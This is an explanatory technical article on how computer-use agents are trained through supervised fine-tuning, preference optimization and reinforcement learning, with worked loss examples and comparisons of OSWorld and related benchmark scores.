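# Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in computer-use agents, and what each stage contributes

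## How computer-use agents work and why they are trained in two stages

A computer-use agent is an AI model that completes tasks on a computer or phone by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and sometimes code. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the model carries it out through the same windows and menus a person would use. Developers of open models (those whose trained weights anyone can download) usually train them in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy recorded demonstrations of tasks done correctly. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's final skill comes from each stage, and their measurements conflict.

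### One task from start to finish

In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a complete run by an agent they trained. Its task was to install a visual theme called Orchis on a Linux desktop and switch to it. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, writes a short thought about what to do next, and issues an action, such as a click at given coordinates. The computer carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. In this run, the agent browsed a website of desktop themes, downloaded the right archive, unpacked it in a terminal at step 34 and applied the theme with a settings command at step 38. The run ended at step 47, when a program checked the machine and returned a score of 1.0, meaning success.

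The trained model, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, is the policy. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) contains a typical formula for it:

P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, Wₙ, oₙ, Eₙ)

Here tₙ is the thought at step n, aₙ the action and oₙ the current observation, usually a screenshot. Wₙ holds the last few steps in full, and Eₙ is a compressed summary of older ones, which keeps long tasks from overloading the model with images. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory:

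τ = {(t₀, a₀, o₀), (t₁, a₁, o₁), …, (t_T, a_T, o_T)}

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or a stronger model produces and the agent learns to copy. A rollout is a trajectory that the model in training produces by acting in a live environment. A verifier is a program that inspects the final state of the computer and returns a score, called the outcome reward.

### What each stage learns from

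Suppose a person had recorded themselves doing the theme task. SFT trains the model on the recording one step at a time. At step 34, for example, it raises the probability of the command the person typed, given the instruction, the history and the current screenshot. The model does not operate a computer during this stage. It learns from the person's correct actions, and a 47-step demonstration provides 47 of them.

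RL needs a live machine. The model attempts the task several times, the verifier checks after each attempt whether the new theme is in place, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the actions in the successful rollouts. Because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, it can find a route that no demonstrator took. However, the training signal is much sparser, since a 47-step rollout yields a single number that doesn't show which actions mattered. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent gets zero whether it fails at the first part of a long task or the ninth.

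That thinness is the main reason for putting imitation first. Lv and colleagues explain that under GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a standard set of desktop tasks, reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model that handles text and images, completes 5.0% of the tasks. If its chance of success were 5% on every task, about two thirds of all groups of eight attempts would contain no success. OpenCUA-72B, which the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI built from that same model using demonstrations alone, completes 45.0%. At that rate, fewer than one group in a hundred would contain no success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true share of such groups is higher for both models, but the difference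 between the models would still be large.

Developers follow supervised fine-tuning with RL partly because recorded demonstrations have limits. People rarely record themselves using a computer in a form that a model can learn from, and even more rarely record their reasoning, so good demonstrations are scarce and expensive. They also tend to show tasks going well, which means they usually leave out how to recover from a mistake such as clicking the wrong link. A model that makes mistakes will reach screens that no demonstration covers.

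### How the benchmarks score an agent

The usual test is OSWorld, released in April 2024, a set of 369 tasks on real desktop software. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, according to the *OSWorld* project page, so many results cover 361. The tasks are modest. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the examples of adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. Each task has its own verifier, which checks only the final state of the machine, not the steps that led there. At launch, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to the OSU NLP Group's *OSWorld* entry. XLANG Lab, which developed the benchmark, released a corrected version in July 2025 and described it in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

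An OSWorld score is hard to interpret without its step limit, the number of actions after which the tester stops the agent, usually 15, 50 or 100. In the results that Yutori reproduces, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes 42.9% of tasks within 15 steps, 58.1% within 50 and 62.9% within 100. OpenCUA-72B gains six percentage points between 15 and 50 steps and almost nothing after that. The limit can therefore change the gap between two models, or even which one scores higher.

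Scores also vary by chance. Two runs of ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B at the 100-step limit had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and most leaderboard entries rest on a single run. A gap of two or three points between an SFT model and its RL successor may be noise unless the developers repeated the test. Comparisons between scores from different dates are even less reliable because, as Epoch AI warns, the benchmark has changed.

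Three other benchmarks recur in the literature. WindowsAgentArena has 154 tasks on Windows, and AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated phone; both use verifiers. Specialised agents can complete nearly all of AndroidWorld's simpler, single-app tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Testers cannot inspect the servers of a real shop or airline, so a person or a judge model (a model that reads the trajectory) has to judge whether the agent did the task. Its scores, unlike those of the other two benchmarks, therefore depend on the quality of that judgement.

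### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Early automation software followed hand-written rules. Once large language models could interpret instructions, developers built frameworks around commercial models such as GPT-4o, with prompts and separate modules for planning, memory and locating buttons. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) argued in *UI-TARS* for replacing these frameworks with one model trained end to end. Their January 2025 model, also called UI-TARS, receives the state of the computer only as screenshots. The team trained it on about 50 billion tokens, including recorded action traces to which they had added written thoughts. Annotators then corrected the agent's errors, and the team trained it on the pairs of wrong and corrected actions, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). None of this training used live reward. UI-TARS completed 24.6% of OSWorld tasks within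 50 steps, compared with 22.0% for Anthropic's Claude at the time.

Reinforcement learning (RL) on live interfaces had already begun in smaller settings. Lv and colleagues trace it to DigiRL, a 2024 system for Android phones, and WebRL, which extended the approach to websites. ByteDance introduced RL to its UI-TARS series with UI-TARS-1.5 in April 2025 and made it central to UI-TARS-2 that September. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, the model completes 47.5% of OSWorld tasks and 50.6% of those in WindowsAgentArena. Its success rate is higher on the phone tasks of AndroidWorld, at 73.3%, and on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web, at 88.2%.

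UI-TARS-2 adds a stage of continual pre-training on tutorials, videos and other broad material before SFT, and repeats the whole sequence in cycles. After each round, the RL model generates new trajectories, and the good ones join the SFT data for the next round. From the second round on, the model is therefore imitating some trajectories that came from earlier RL, and its score after SFT already includes some of the benefit of RL. This makes it doubtful that credit can be cleanly divided between the two stages.

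The table tracks the field's progress on OSWorld-Verified, using results that Yutori reproduces. Each date is when the result was recorded, which can be months after the model's release.

| Model | Developer | Date of result | Step limit | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | ByteDance, Tsinghua University | July 2025 | 100 | 27.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ByteDance, Tsinghua University | July 2025 | 100 | 27.4% |
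| OpenCUA-72B | University of Hong Kong, Moonshot AI | October 2025 | 100 | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-2 | ByteDance | October 2025 | 100 | 53.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Meituan | January 2026 | 50 | 56.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 100 | 63.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | Alibaba | March 2026 | 50 | 55.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 100 | 73.1% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | H Company | April 2026 | 100 | 80.4% |
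| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 100 | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | August 2026 | 100 | 86.0% |

Differences in the column of scores can't be attributed to RL alone, because the underlying models and the demonstrations improved over the same months, and the developers differ in size and budget. OpenCUA-72B, which had no RL, scores well above the smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had some. Small models have also caught up quickly. Lv and colleagues report 68.7% on OSWorld for a model with 9 billion parameters, trained with RL on tasks that other AI models had generated.

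### Where scores stand in late 2026

The best agents now score above the human figure of about 72% on the original benchmark. The open models Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 slightly exceeded it in the first half of 2026, and the closed Claude Fable 5 leads the models that work through the screen alone. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that can also run code, reached 90.2% in July.

These tasks are short, though. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original. In one, an expense claim, the agent must read a policy, match receipts to bank records, notice an email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. Each task is scored on about 27 checkpoints. The strict score counts only tasks that pass all of them, and the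 partial score gives credit for progress.

In the first tests, in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks on the strict score, while MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 completed 4.6% each. Open and closed models with similar scores on OSWorld-Verified had very different scores here. The agents lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work, but they seldom failed at clicking or typing.

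Scores have since risen fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a partial score of 72.6% on the subset of tasks that need no internet access. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 58.3%, up from 22.1% for Kimi K2.6. Strict completion rates remain much lower. The tracker Steel.dev lists 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as the best result, excluding the 41.7% Anthropic obtained for Claude Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading.

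Most published comparisons between SFT and RL use open models and tests like the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a few minutes. It is an open question how far the results apply to work that lasts an hour or more.

### Three meanings of "the gains"

People disagree over which stage matters more partly because they measure gains from different baselines. For example, a hypothetical model might complete 5% of a benchmark's tasks before any agent training, 45% after SFT and 55% after RL. RL would have supplied a fifth of the 50-percentage-point gain over the original model, but all of the 10-point gain over the SFT model. Someone who writes that "the gains come from reinforcement learning" may mean only the gain over the SFT model, and in that sense the statement is true of any model that improves during RL.

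Even the comparison with the untrained model does not fully separate the contributions of the two stages, because they depend on each other. RL might not have added the last 10 points without the 40 before them, since a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward. More or better demonstrations might also have added those 10 points without RL. Testing these possibilities requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of the training and keeps the rest fixed.

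The gain can also mean improvement on tasks involving software, websites or operating systems that the training did not cover. If an agent practises on LibreOffice tasks and is then tested on other LibreOffice tasks, a higher score may reflect better computer use in general or only better use of LibreOffice. The invented model's 10-point gain from RL could disappear on new software. It could also persist while part of the SFT gain disappears, in which case RL would matter more than its share of the benchmark score suggests.

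## The first stage: supervised training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning, which researchers also call behaviour cloning, minimises the negative log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrated thoughts and actions:

L(θ) = −Σₙ log P_θ(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, hₙ, oₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, hₙ is the history before step n, and tₙ, aₙ and oₙ are again the thought, action and screenshot. The sum runs over every step of every demonstration. In UI-TARS, the history contains all earlier thoughts and actions but only the last five earlier screenshots.

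Thoughts and actions are both strings of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so the log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In step 34 of the theme task, for example, the agent unpacks an archive. A person demonstrating this step might type "tar xf Orchis.tar.xz". If that command is four tokens, and the untrained model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, then the command's probability, leaving out the thought, is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.09, and its loss is −ln 0.09, or about 2.41. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss. At the model's output, the push on each correct token is proportional to one minus its current probability, so the fourth token gets a push of 0.75 and the first only 0.1. If a few updates raise the fourth probability to 0.75 and leave the others alone, the command's probability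 triples to 0.27 and the loss falls to about 1.31.

This loss only measures agreement with the recording. A user can reopen a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut or through the history menu. If the demonstrator used the menu, training makes the shortcut less likely, although it works just as well. The history hₙ also comes from the recording, so the model's predictions never affect which screenshot it sees next in training.

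Each step of a demonstration can serve as a separate training example. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, turned 93,000 trajectories into 3.1 million examples this way. They formatted each example's history exactly as the agent would receive it in use, with the three latest screenshots as images and older steps as a text summary.

### The supervised data behind UI-TARS

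Qin and colleagues began by training their model to read screens, because a model that can't do this gains little from demonstrations. A desktop screenshot may contain hundreds of elements, some of them icons only 10 pixels wide. The researchers collected screenshots of websites, apps and operating systems, along with the type, position and text of each element, and built exercises from them. The model had to describe single elements, caption whole screens, answer questions about an interface and recognise elements by markers drawn on the image. It also had to compare consecutive screenshots and describe what had changed and whether a click or keystroke had occurred, a skill an agent needs to notice when a click has had no effect.

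The next skill is grounding, which means finding the point on the screen that matches a description. Each example pairs a screenshot and a phrase, such as "the red Submit button", with the coordinates of the button's centre. The coordinates are relative to the size of the screen, so the same format works at any resolution. Software can extract these examples automatically, so they are plentiful. The public datasets the team used contained about 18 million labelled elements but only about 151,000 multi-step action traces. Nearly all the traces came from phones, and none from desktop computers.

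ByteDance therefore had annotators carry out tasks on PCs while a tool recorded them. Their traces averaged 14.9 steps, about twice the length of the public web traces. The team converted everything to one set of actions, which treats a tap on a phone and a click on Windows as the same action, so that practice on one device could help on another. Two more actions let the model declare a task finished or ask the user to step in, for example to log in. To give the model general knowledge of how programs work, the team also trained it on about six million illustrated software tutorials drawn from two large web datasets.

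Qin and colleagues then trained the general model Qwen2-VL in several phases, on about 50 billion tokens in total. Continual pre-training used nearly all the data at a constant learning rate. A shorter annealing phase used only the best subsets and produced the model they call UI-TARS-SFT, which they later trained further with DPO. With a limit of 15 steps, the 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS-SFT completed 17.7% of OSWorld tasks and the 72-billion version 18.8%. Size mattered much more on AndroidWorld, where the scores were 33.0% and 46.6%. These results don't come purely from copying recordings, because the annealing data already included human corrections of the model's own mistakes.

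### Supplying the missing thoughts

Recordings of clicks and keystrokes show what people did but not why. Qin and colleagues first filled the gap with a method called ActRe, in which a vision-language model (VLM) receives the recorded action and writes a thought that could have led to it:

tₙ = VLM(instruction, hₙ, oₙ, aₙ)

The model is given the person's action before it writes the reason for it. If the person clicked the File menu, the model can write a plausible reason for that click without working out why it was better than the alternatives. An agent trained on such thoughts may learn to produce justifications that have little to do with its choices.

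Their fix is thought bootstrapping, which hides the recorded action from the model that writes the thoughts. An early version of UI-TARS sees the instruction, history and screenshot, and generates several thought-action pairs. The team keeps a thought only if its action matches the recorded one. Each kept thought therefore preceded a correct action, although that action may have been a lucky guess. The method helps least on the hardest steps, because it produces a usable thought only if the early model finds the right action in at least one try.

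ByteDance later changed its approach. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* says that adding reasoning to recorded actions afterwards "proved ineffective" in a pilot study, because nobody could reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking. For the continual pre-training of UI-TARS-2, annotators instead spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked on their own computers. Speech recognition transcribed the audio, and a language model cleaned up the text before the team matched it to the actions. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices had to work out unfamiliar ones by trial and error or by searching the web, so the data included examples of people getting stuck and recovering.

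However, thoughts that a model adds to human recordings afterwards can be very useful. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained a model on about 27,000 recordings without any reasoning, and the model completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. With the full recipe, which includes reasoning, a model trained on a similar amount of data scored 18.5%. The recipe also changed the history format and the training data mixture, but the team identifies the reasoning as an important driver of the gain.

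The reasoning in OpenCUA's demonstrations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was given the recorded human action, as in ActRe, so the "human" demonstrations are partly model-made. OpenCUA added a step that compared the screenshots before and after each action to look for errors. Another step generated the thought, using a red marker at the point of the click and an enlarged view of the area around it. ByteDance wanted to recover the annotator's real thoughts, whereas the OpenCUA team needed only thoughts that improved the agent, which may explain their different verdicts.

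Thinking before each action does not always help. Qin and colleagues prompted UI-TARS-7B to act with and without thoughts. On three benchmarks that resembled its training data, thinking slightly lowered the model's accuracy when it had a single try at each step. On AndroidWorld, for which it had no matching training data, thinking clearly raised its success rate.

### Recordings of people

Wang and colleagues released AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 recordings, with about 12,000 from Windows and about 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu. The recordings cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites, and average 18.6 steps. Annotators worked on their own computers, and the team rejected tasks with fewer than five steps.

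A recording of a single task can contain thousands of mouse and keyboard events. The team merged these into whole actions, so that a series of key presses became a typed phrase and a mouse movement became part of the click that followed it. They then paired each action with a screenshot, using the last distinct frame before the mouse began to move. A frame from the moment of the click would reveal the answer, because the pointer would already be on the button.

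They also allowed the annotators to make mistakes. The model does not train on a step that the checking prompt flags as wrong, but the recording continues past it, and the reasoning for later steps can refer to the error and correct it. This gives the model some practice in recovering from errors.

More recordings helped, even when they came from a different operating system. A small model trained on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings scored 9.8% on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu. Adding 3,000 more Ubuntu recordings, along with recordings from Windows and macOS, raised the score to 18.5%.

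### Demonstrations from other models

In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) considered human annotation too expensive for complex tasks and the output of any one model too uniform. They assembled about 8,000 tasks with programs to check the results, and had several closed commercial models attempt each one. For tasks with both successes and failures, they fine-tuned their own model on the first batch of trajectories and had it generate more. For tasks that no model had solved, they picked a model at random from a pool to choose each action, so that one could get past a point where another was stuck. They kept only successful trajectories, which contained more than 180,000 steps. Training on these raised the OSWorld score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 31.9%. Tasks that involved several applications remained hard, and the score on them rose from 3.3% to 10.8%.

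Demonstrations from a single strong model can be enough for supervised training. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to demonstrate tasks with both the screen and a code tool. An evaluator scored each run, and further filters removed badly formed actions, which cut 83,000 training samples to about 31,000. The team mixed these with 40,000 general samples on subjects such as coding and reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3.5-27B's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 46.50% to 62.75%.

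Yang and colleagues tested how much the teacher matters by having Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 demonstrate the same 800 tasks. The model trained on Kimi's demonstrations scored 54.03% and the one trained on Claude's scored 58.77%, up from 46.50% before training. If the team kept only successful runs here too, Claude, the stronger teacher, may also have provided more training data, so the 4.74-point gap could reflect the quantity of demonstrations as well as their quality. The model trained on Kimi's demonstrations still scored well below Kimi K2.5 itself, which completes 63.3% of the tasks through the screen alone.

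A student model can outperform its teacher when the training data is filtered to include only the teacher's successful runs. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected Kimi K2.5's attempts at tasks in 16 desktop applications and kept 4,923 runs that GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, scored at least 0.75 out of 1. On the team's own benchmark of 160 tasks, the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.582, against 0.522 for Kimi K2.5. The filter was accurate, since human reviewers considered 475 of 480 accepted runs fully successful. But GPT-5.4 also scored the benchmark, so the student may have improved partly by learning to produce runs that GPT-5.4 scores highly.

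Training on demonstrations can also make an agent worse. When Jung and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5 on the human recordings in AgentNet, its OSWorld score fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training it instead on 93,000 trajectories from Kimi K2.5 raised the score to 45.0%. They attribute the drop to the human data being noisy and consisting mostly of single-application tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same source of data greatly improved the general models in the OpenCUA project. UI-TARS-1.5 was already a trained agent with its own patterns of behavior and way of writing actions, and new demonstrations can disrupt these. Even the run on Kimi's trajectories scored only 11.7% early in training before it improved.

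The human recordings still produced weaker models after a similar amount of training. After about 700 updates, models trained on Kimi's trajectories scored 27.3% with ordinary sampling and 30.9% when the team balanced the combinations of applications. The final 45.0% is probably somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model and some of the training tasks began from OSWorld's own desktop setups.

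### How far imitation alone can go

The table shows scores before and after supervised training, with no reinforcement learning added. The last row uses a subset of 244 OSWorld tasks.

| Starting model | Demonstrator | Before | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | People, plus some model-made runs | 5.0% | 45.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Several closed models | 15.2% | 31.9% | Lai and colleagues |
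| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi K2.5 | 26.3% | 45.0% | Jung and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 62.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 40.2% | Shi and colleagues |

OpenCUA-72B improved the most, but it started from a model with almost no skill at operating a computer. By 2026, the starting models were much better. Qwen3.5-27B completed more tasks before this training than OpenCUA-72B did after it, so a smaller gain took it to a higher score. The rows also differ in the tools the agents could use and the version of the benchmark, so they don't show which kind of demonstrator is best. OpenCUA-72B isn't a pure test of human data either, because its training included 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 produced with the help of a grounding model.

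The gain in the last row depends on the command line. Shi and colleagues highlight a rise of 16.8 points on OSWorld, but that figure is the difference between the trained model's score when it used only the screen (23.4%) and its score when it could also issue commands (40.2%). Training raised the score with commands from 24.6% to 40.2%, while the screen-only score rose from 21.7% to 23.4%, a difference of about four tasks. The demonstrations taught the model to use commands but did little to improve its clicking. OS-Helix improved more broadly. With its code tool switched off, the trained model scored 52.13%, between five and ten points above the untrained model, depending on which of two published baselines one uses.

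These teams also tested whether imitation carries over to unfamiliar software, and they got very different results. Yang and colleagues removed all demonstrations from the nine application areas that OSWorld covers, which cut the desktop data from about 31,000 samples to 17,000. The score fell only from 62.75% to 62.31%, a difference of fewer than two tasks. When Shi and colleagues trained only on applications outside OSWorld, their model rose from 24.2% to 27.4%, compared with 40.2% when the training also covered the tested applications.

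The kind of action each agent learned may explain much of this. OS-Helix writes ordinary Python and shell commands, which work much the same way whichever application produced the file. The CUA-Universe model chooses from about 400 special commands, most of which work in only one application, so practice with a video editor's commands is of limited use in a spreadsheet. OS-Helix also started from a larger, stronger model, which probably already knew the tested applications and mainly needed to learn when to click and when to write code.

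### Why small errors compound

An agent that opens the wrong menu or misses a pop-up window ends up in a state that the demonstrations don't cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from its training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes behaviour cloning as effective for short tasks but prone to such compounding errors on long ones.

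Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets 98% of its steps right, its chance of completing a 30-step task without a mistake is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Raising per-step accuracy to 99% increases that chance by 19 points, to about 74%. For the 47-step theme task, the corresponding figures are 39% and 62%.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. They can often close a wrong menu and carry on, which raises the true success rate. But an error also makes the next one more likely, which lowers the chance of recovery.

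OpenCUA shows that the simple calculation can be far too pessimistic. On a set of held-out recordings, where each step has one or more acceptable actions, OpenCUA-32B chose an acceptable action 79.1% of the time. If a single unacceptable action always made the task fail, the model would complete only about 1% of 19-step tasks. When run live, it completes 34.8% of OSWorld tasks. The two tests use different tasks, but the gap is so large that many of the actions counted as errors must be harmless detours or valid alternatives.

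Small differences between runs can still decide whether a model completes a task. Wang and colleagues ran one of their smaller models 16 times on each OSWorld task, always with its most probable output. The starting conditions were almost identical, differing in details such as the system date. The model solved 20.1% of the tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once across the 16 runs. It was therefore able to complete many tasks that it couldn't complete reliably.

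Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classic mathematical account of the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the cloned policy π errs with average probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator π* encounters. If J is the expected total cost, then:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The policy can make its first error at any of T steps, with an average probability of at most ε at each. After that, it may be in unfamiliar states and act badly at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these gives a bound of T²ε extra bad steps, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. With 30 steps and an error rate of 2%, the bound is 18 extra bad steps. If the error rate stayed at 2% even after a mistake, the expected number would be only 0.6.

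This is a worst case, and it counts bad steps, whereas OSWorld counts only whether the task succeeded. A task can fail only once, so if the demonstrator always succeeds, the same reasoning limits the chance of failure to Tε, or 60% in this example. The 45% from the simple calculation is within that limit.

### Learning from the states the model reaches

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary imitation. The trained policy then acts on its own, though the expert may take some of the steps in early rounds, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action they would have taken there. The policy retrains on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The training data then covers the wrong menus and missed pop-ups that the original demonstrations left out.

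After enough rounds, the best policy satisfies a better bound, with an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant. ε measures errors in the situations that the learned policies reach, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to undo, such as opening the wrong menu, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. DAgger's guarantee is much weaker for tasks where the policy can make irreversible errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

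Some current systems accumulate training data over rounds as DAgger does, but without an expert to label it. In *CUA-Master* (2026), each round of supervised training adds newly verified trajectories to all the earlier ones and restarts from the same base model, to prevent drift across rounds. These trajectories show routes that worked, whereas DAgger's labels give the right action in places where the model was going wrong.

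The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes how ByteDance collected supervised data by having human experts correct the model as it worked. An annotator receives a task on a live virtual machine or in a browser. At each step, the latest version of the model proposes actions along with its reasoning, and the annotator accepts a proposal or writes a better thought and action. The computer carries out the choice, and the next screen appears. ByteDance regularly updates the model and the tasks so that annotators keep working on the current model's weaknesses. For the original UI-TARS, annotators corrected runs after they were over, so they could not change what happened next.

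The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* calls this supervision strictly on-policy, meaning it comes from situations the current model itself reaches. That is accurate while the annotator accepts the model's proposals, but after a correction the next screen follows from the annotator's action, and the model might never have reached it alone. A careful annotator also prevents most mistakes, so the data will contain fewer of the confusing screens that follow a mistake than DAgger would collect by letting the model continue. In return, an early error does not waste the rest of the run, and annotators write out only the steps the model gets wrong. They still have to watch every step, which makes the data expensive to collect in large amounts.

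## Training on the agent's own mistakes and successes without live reward

In the second stage of the original UI-TARS, Qin and colleagues used DPO on human corrections, without live reward. This stage is easy to mistake for reinforcement learning because the paper calls the data collection "online", names one of the filters a "rule-based reward", and uses a loss that comes from an RL objective. The team mentions RL-style fine-tuning of the agent only as a possible future step.

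### How UI-TARS gathered its own runs

Each round began with a set of task instructions, some written by people and some by models. The current version of the agent attempted them on hundreds of virtual PCs, and the team put the resulting runs through three filters. Simple rules removed runs with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that changed nothing. A vision-language model then scored the remaining runs, and the team dropped those below a threshold. Finally, people reviewed some of the rest, and when they found an error, they kept only the steps before it.

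The team then fine-tuned the agent on the filtered runs:

Mₙ₊₁ = FineTune(Mₙ, filtered runs of Mₙ)

Here Mₙ is the agent in round n. Annotators revised and extended the instructions, and the new agent started the next round.

The filters only control which steps enter the dataset. The agent imitates each included step as it would a human demonstration, whatever score the run received. Because the filters check whether a run looks sound, not whether it completed the task, a run that looks sound but saved the wrong file could pass.

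### Corrections and recoveries

Annotators also used the agent's mistakes. They found steps in its runs where it had gone wrong and wrote the thought and action it should have produced, which Qin and colleagues call error correction. They then left the mistake in place and labelled the following step with a thought that acknowledged the mistake and an action that started to repair it. The team calls this post-reflection.

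Suppose the agent should bookmark a webpage but clicks the close button instead. The error correction label for that screen is to click the bookmark button. The post-reflection label is for the next screen, where the page is gone, and it is to reopen the page. As in DAgger, an expert labels a situation that the agent itself reached, but here the labels go only one step past the mistake.

The team added some of these corrections to the supervised data and computed the loss only on the corrected step, so that the agent would not learn to imitate the mistake before it. Supervised training makes the agent more likely to choose the bookmark button but doesn't specifically teach it to avoid the close button, whereas DPO uses both the correct and the wrong action.

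### The DPO loss

For each pair, let s be the situation (the instruction and history up to that step), a⁺ the corrected action and a⁻ the agent's original one. The loss is:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(P_θ(a⁺|s) / P_SFT(a⁺|s)) − β log(P_θ(a⁻|s) / P_SFT(a⁻|s)))]

P_θ is the model in training, and P_SFT is a frozen copy of the supervised model it started from. The first ratio measures how much more likely the corrected action has become since DPO began, and the second does the same for the wrong action. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The constant β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

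The formula comes from a problem in reinforcement learning: finding the policy that earns the most reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The best policy has a known form:

P*(a|s) = P_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(s,a) = β log(P*(a|s)/P_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s). In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, a judge prefers a⁺ to a⁻ with probability σ(r(s,a⁺) − r(s,a⁻)). Z(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the loss. Developers can therefore train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, describes it as training from preferences "without reinforcement learning".

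Suppose the supervised model in the bookmark example gives the close button a probability of 0.6 and the bookmark button 0.2. With β = 0.5, the loss works out as follows.

- Before DPO, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69.
- After some updates, the bookmark button has risen to 0.4 and the close button has fallen to 0.3. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the difference inside σ is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69. The loss is −log σ(0.69) = 0.41.

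The agent now favours the correct button. If supervised training had instead raised the bookmark button's probability to the same 0.4, with all the other actions shrinking in proportion, the close button would have fallen only to 0.45 and would still be the most likely choice.

The loss has a weakness, though, because it depends only on the gap between the two ratios. If the bookmark button fell to 0.15 and the close button to about 0.11, the loss would again be 0.41, even though most of the probability would have moved to actions that nobody had judged.

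### What DPO added on OSWorld

Qin and colleagues tested their models on OSWorld before and after DPO, with a limit of 15 steps, and averaged each score over three runs. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 17.7% to 18.7% and the 72-billion-parameter model from 18.8% to 22.7%. The small model completed about four more tasks after DPO, and the large one about 14 more.

The small model's gain could be chance, so it is weak evidence that DPO helped. If scores varied between runs as much as those of the later UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 3.9 points, roughly twice that, which is decent evidence that DPO helped it.

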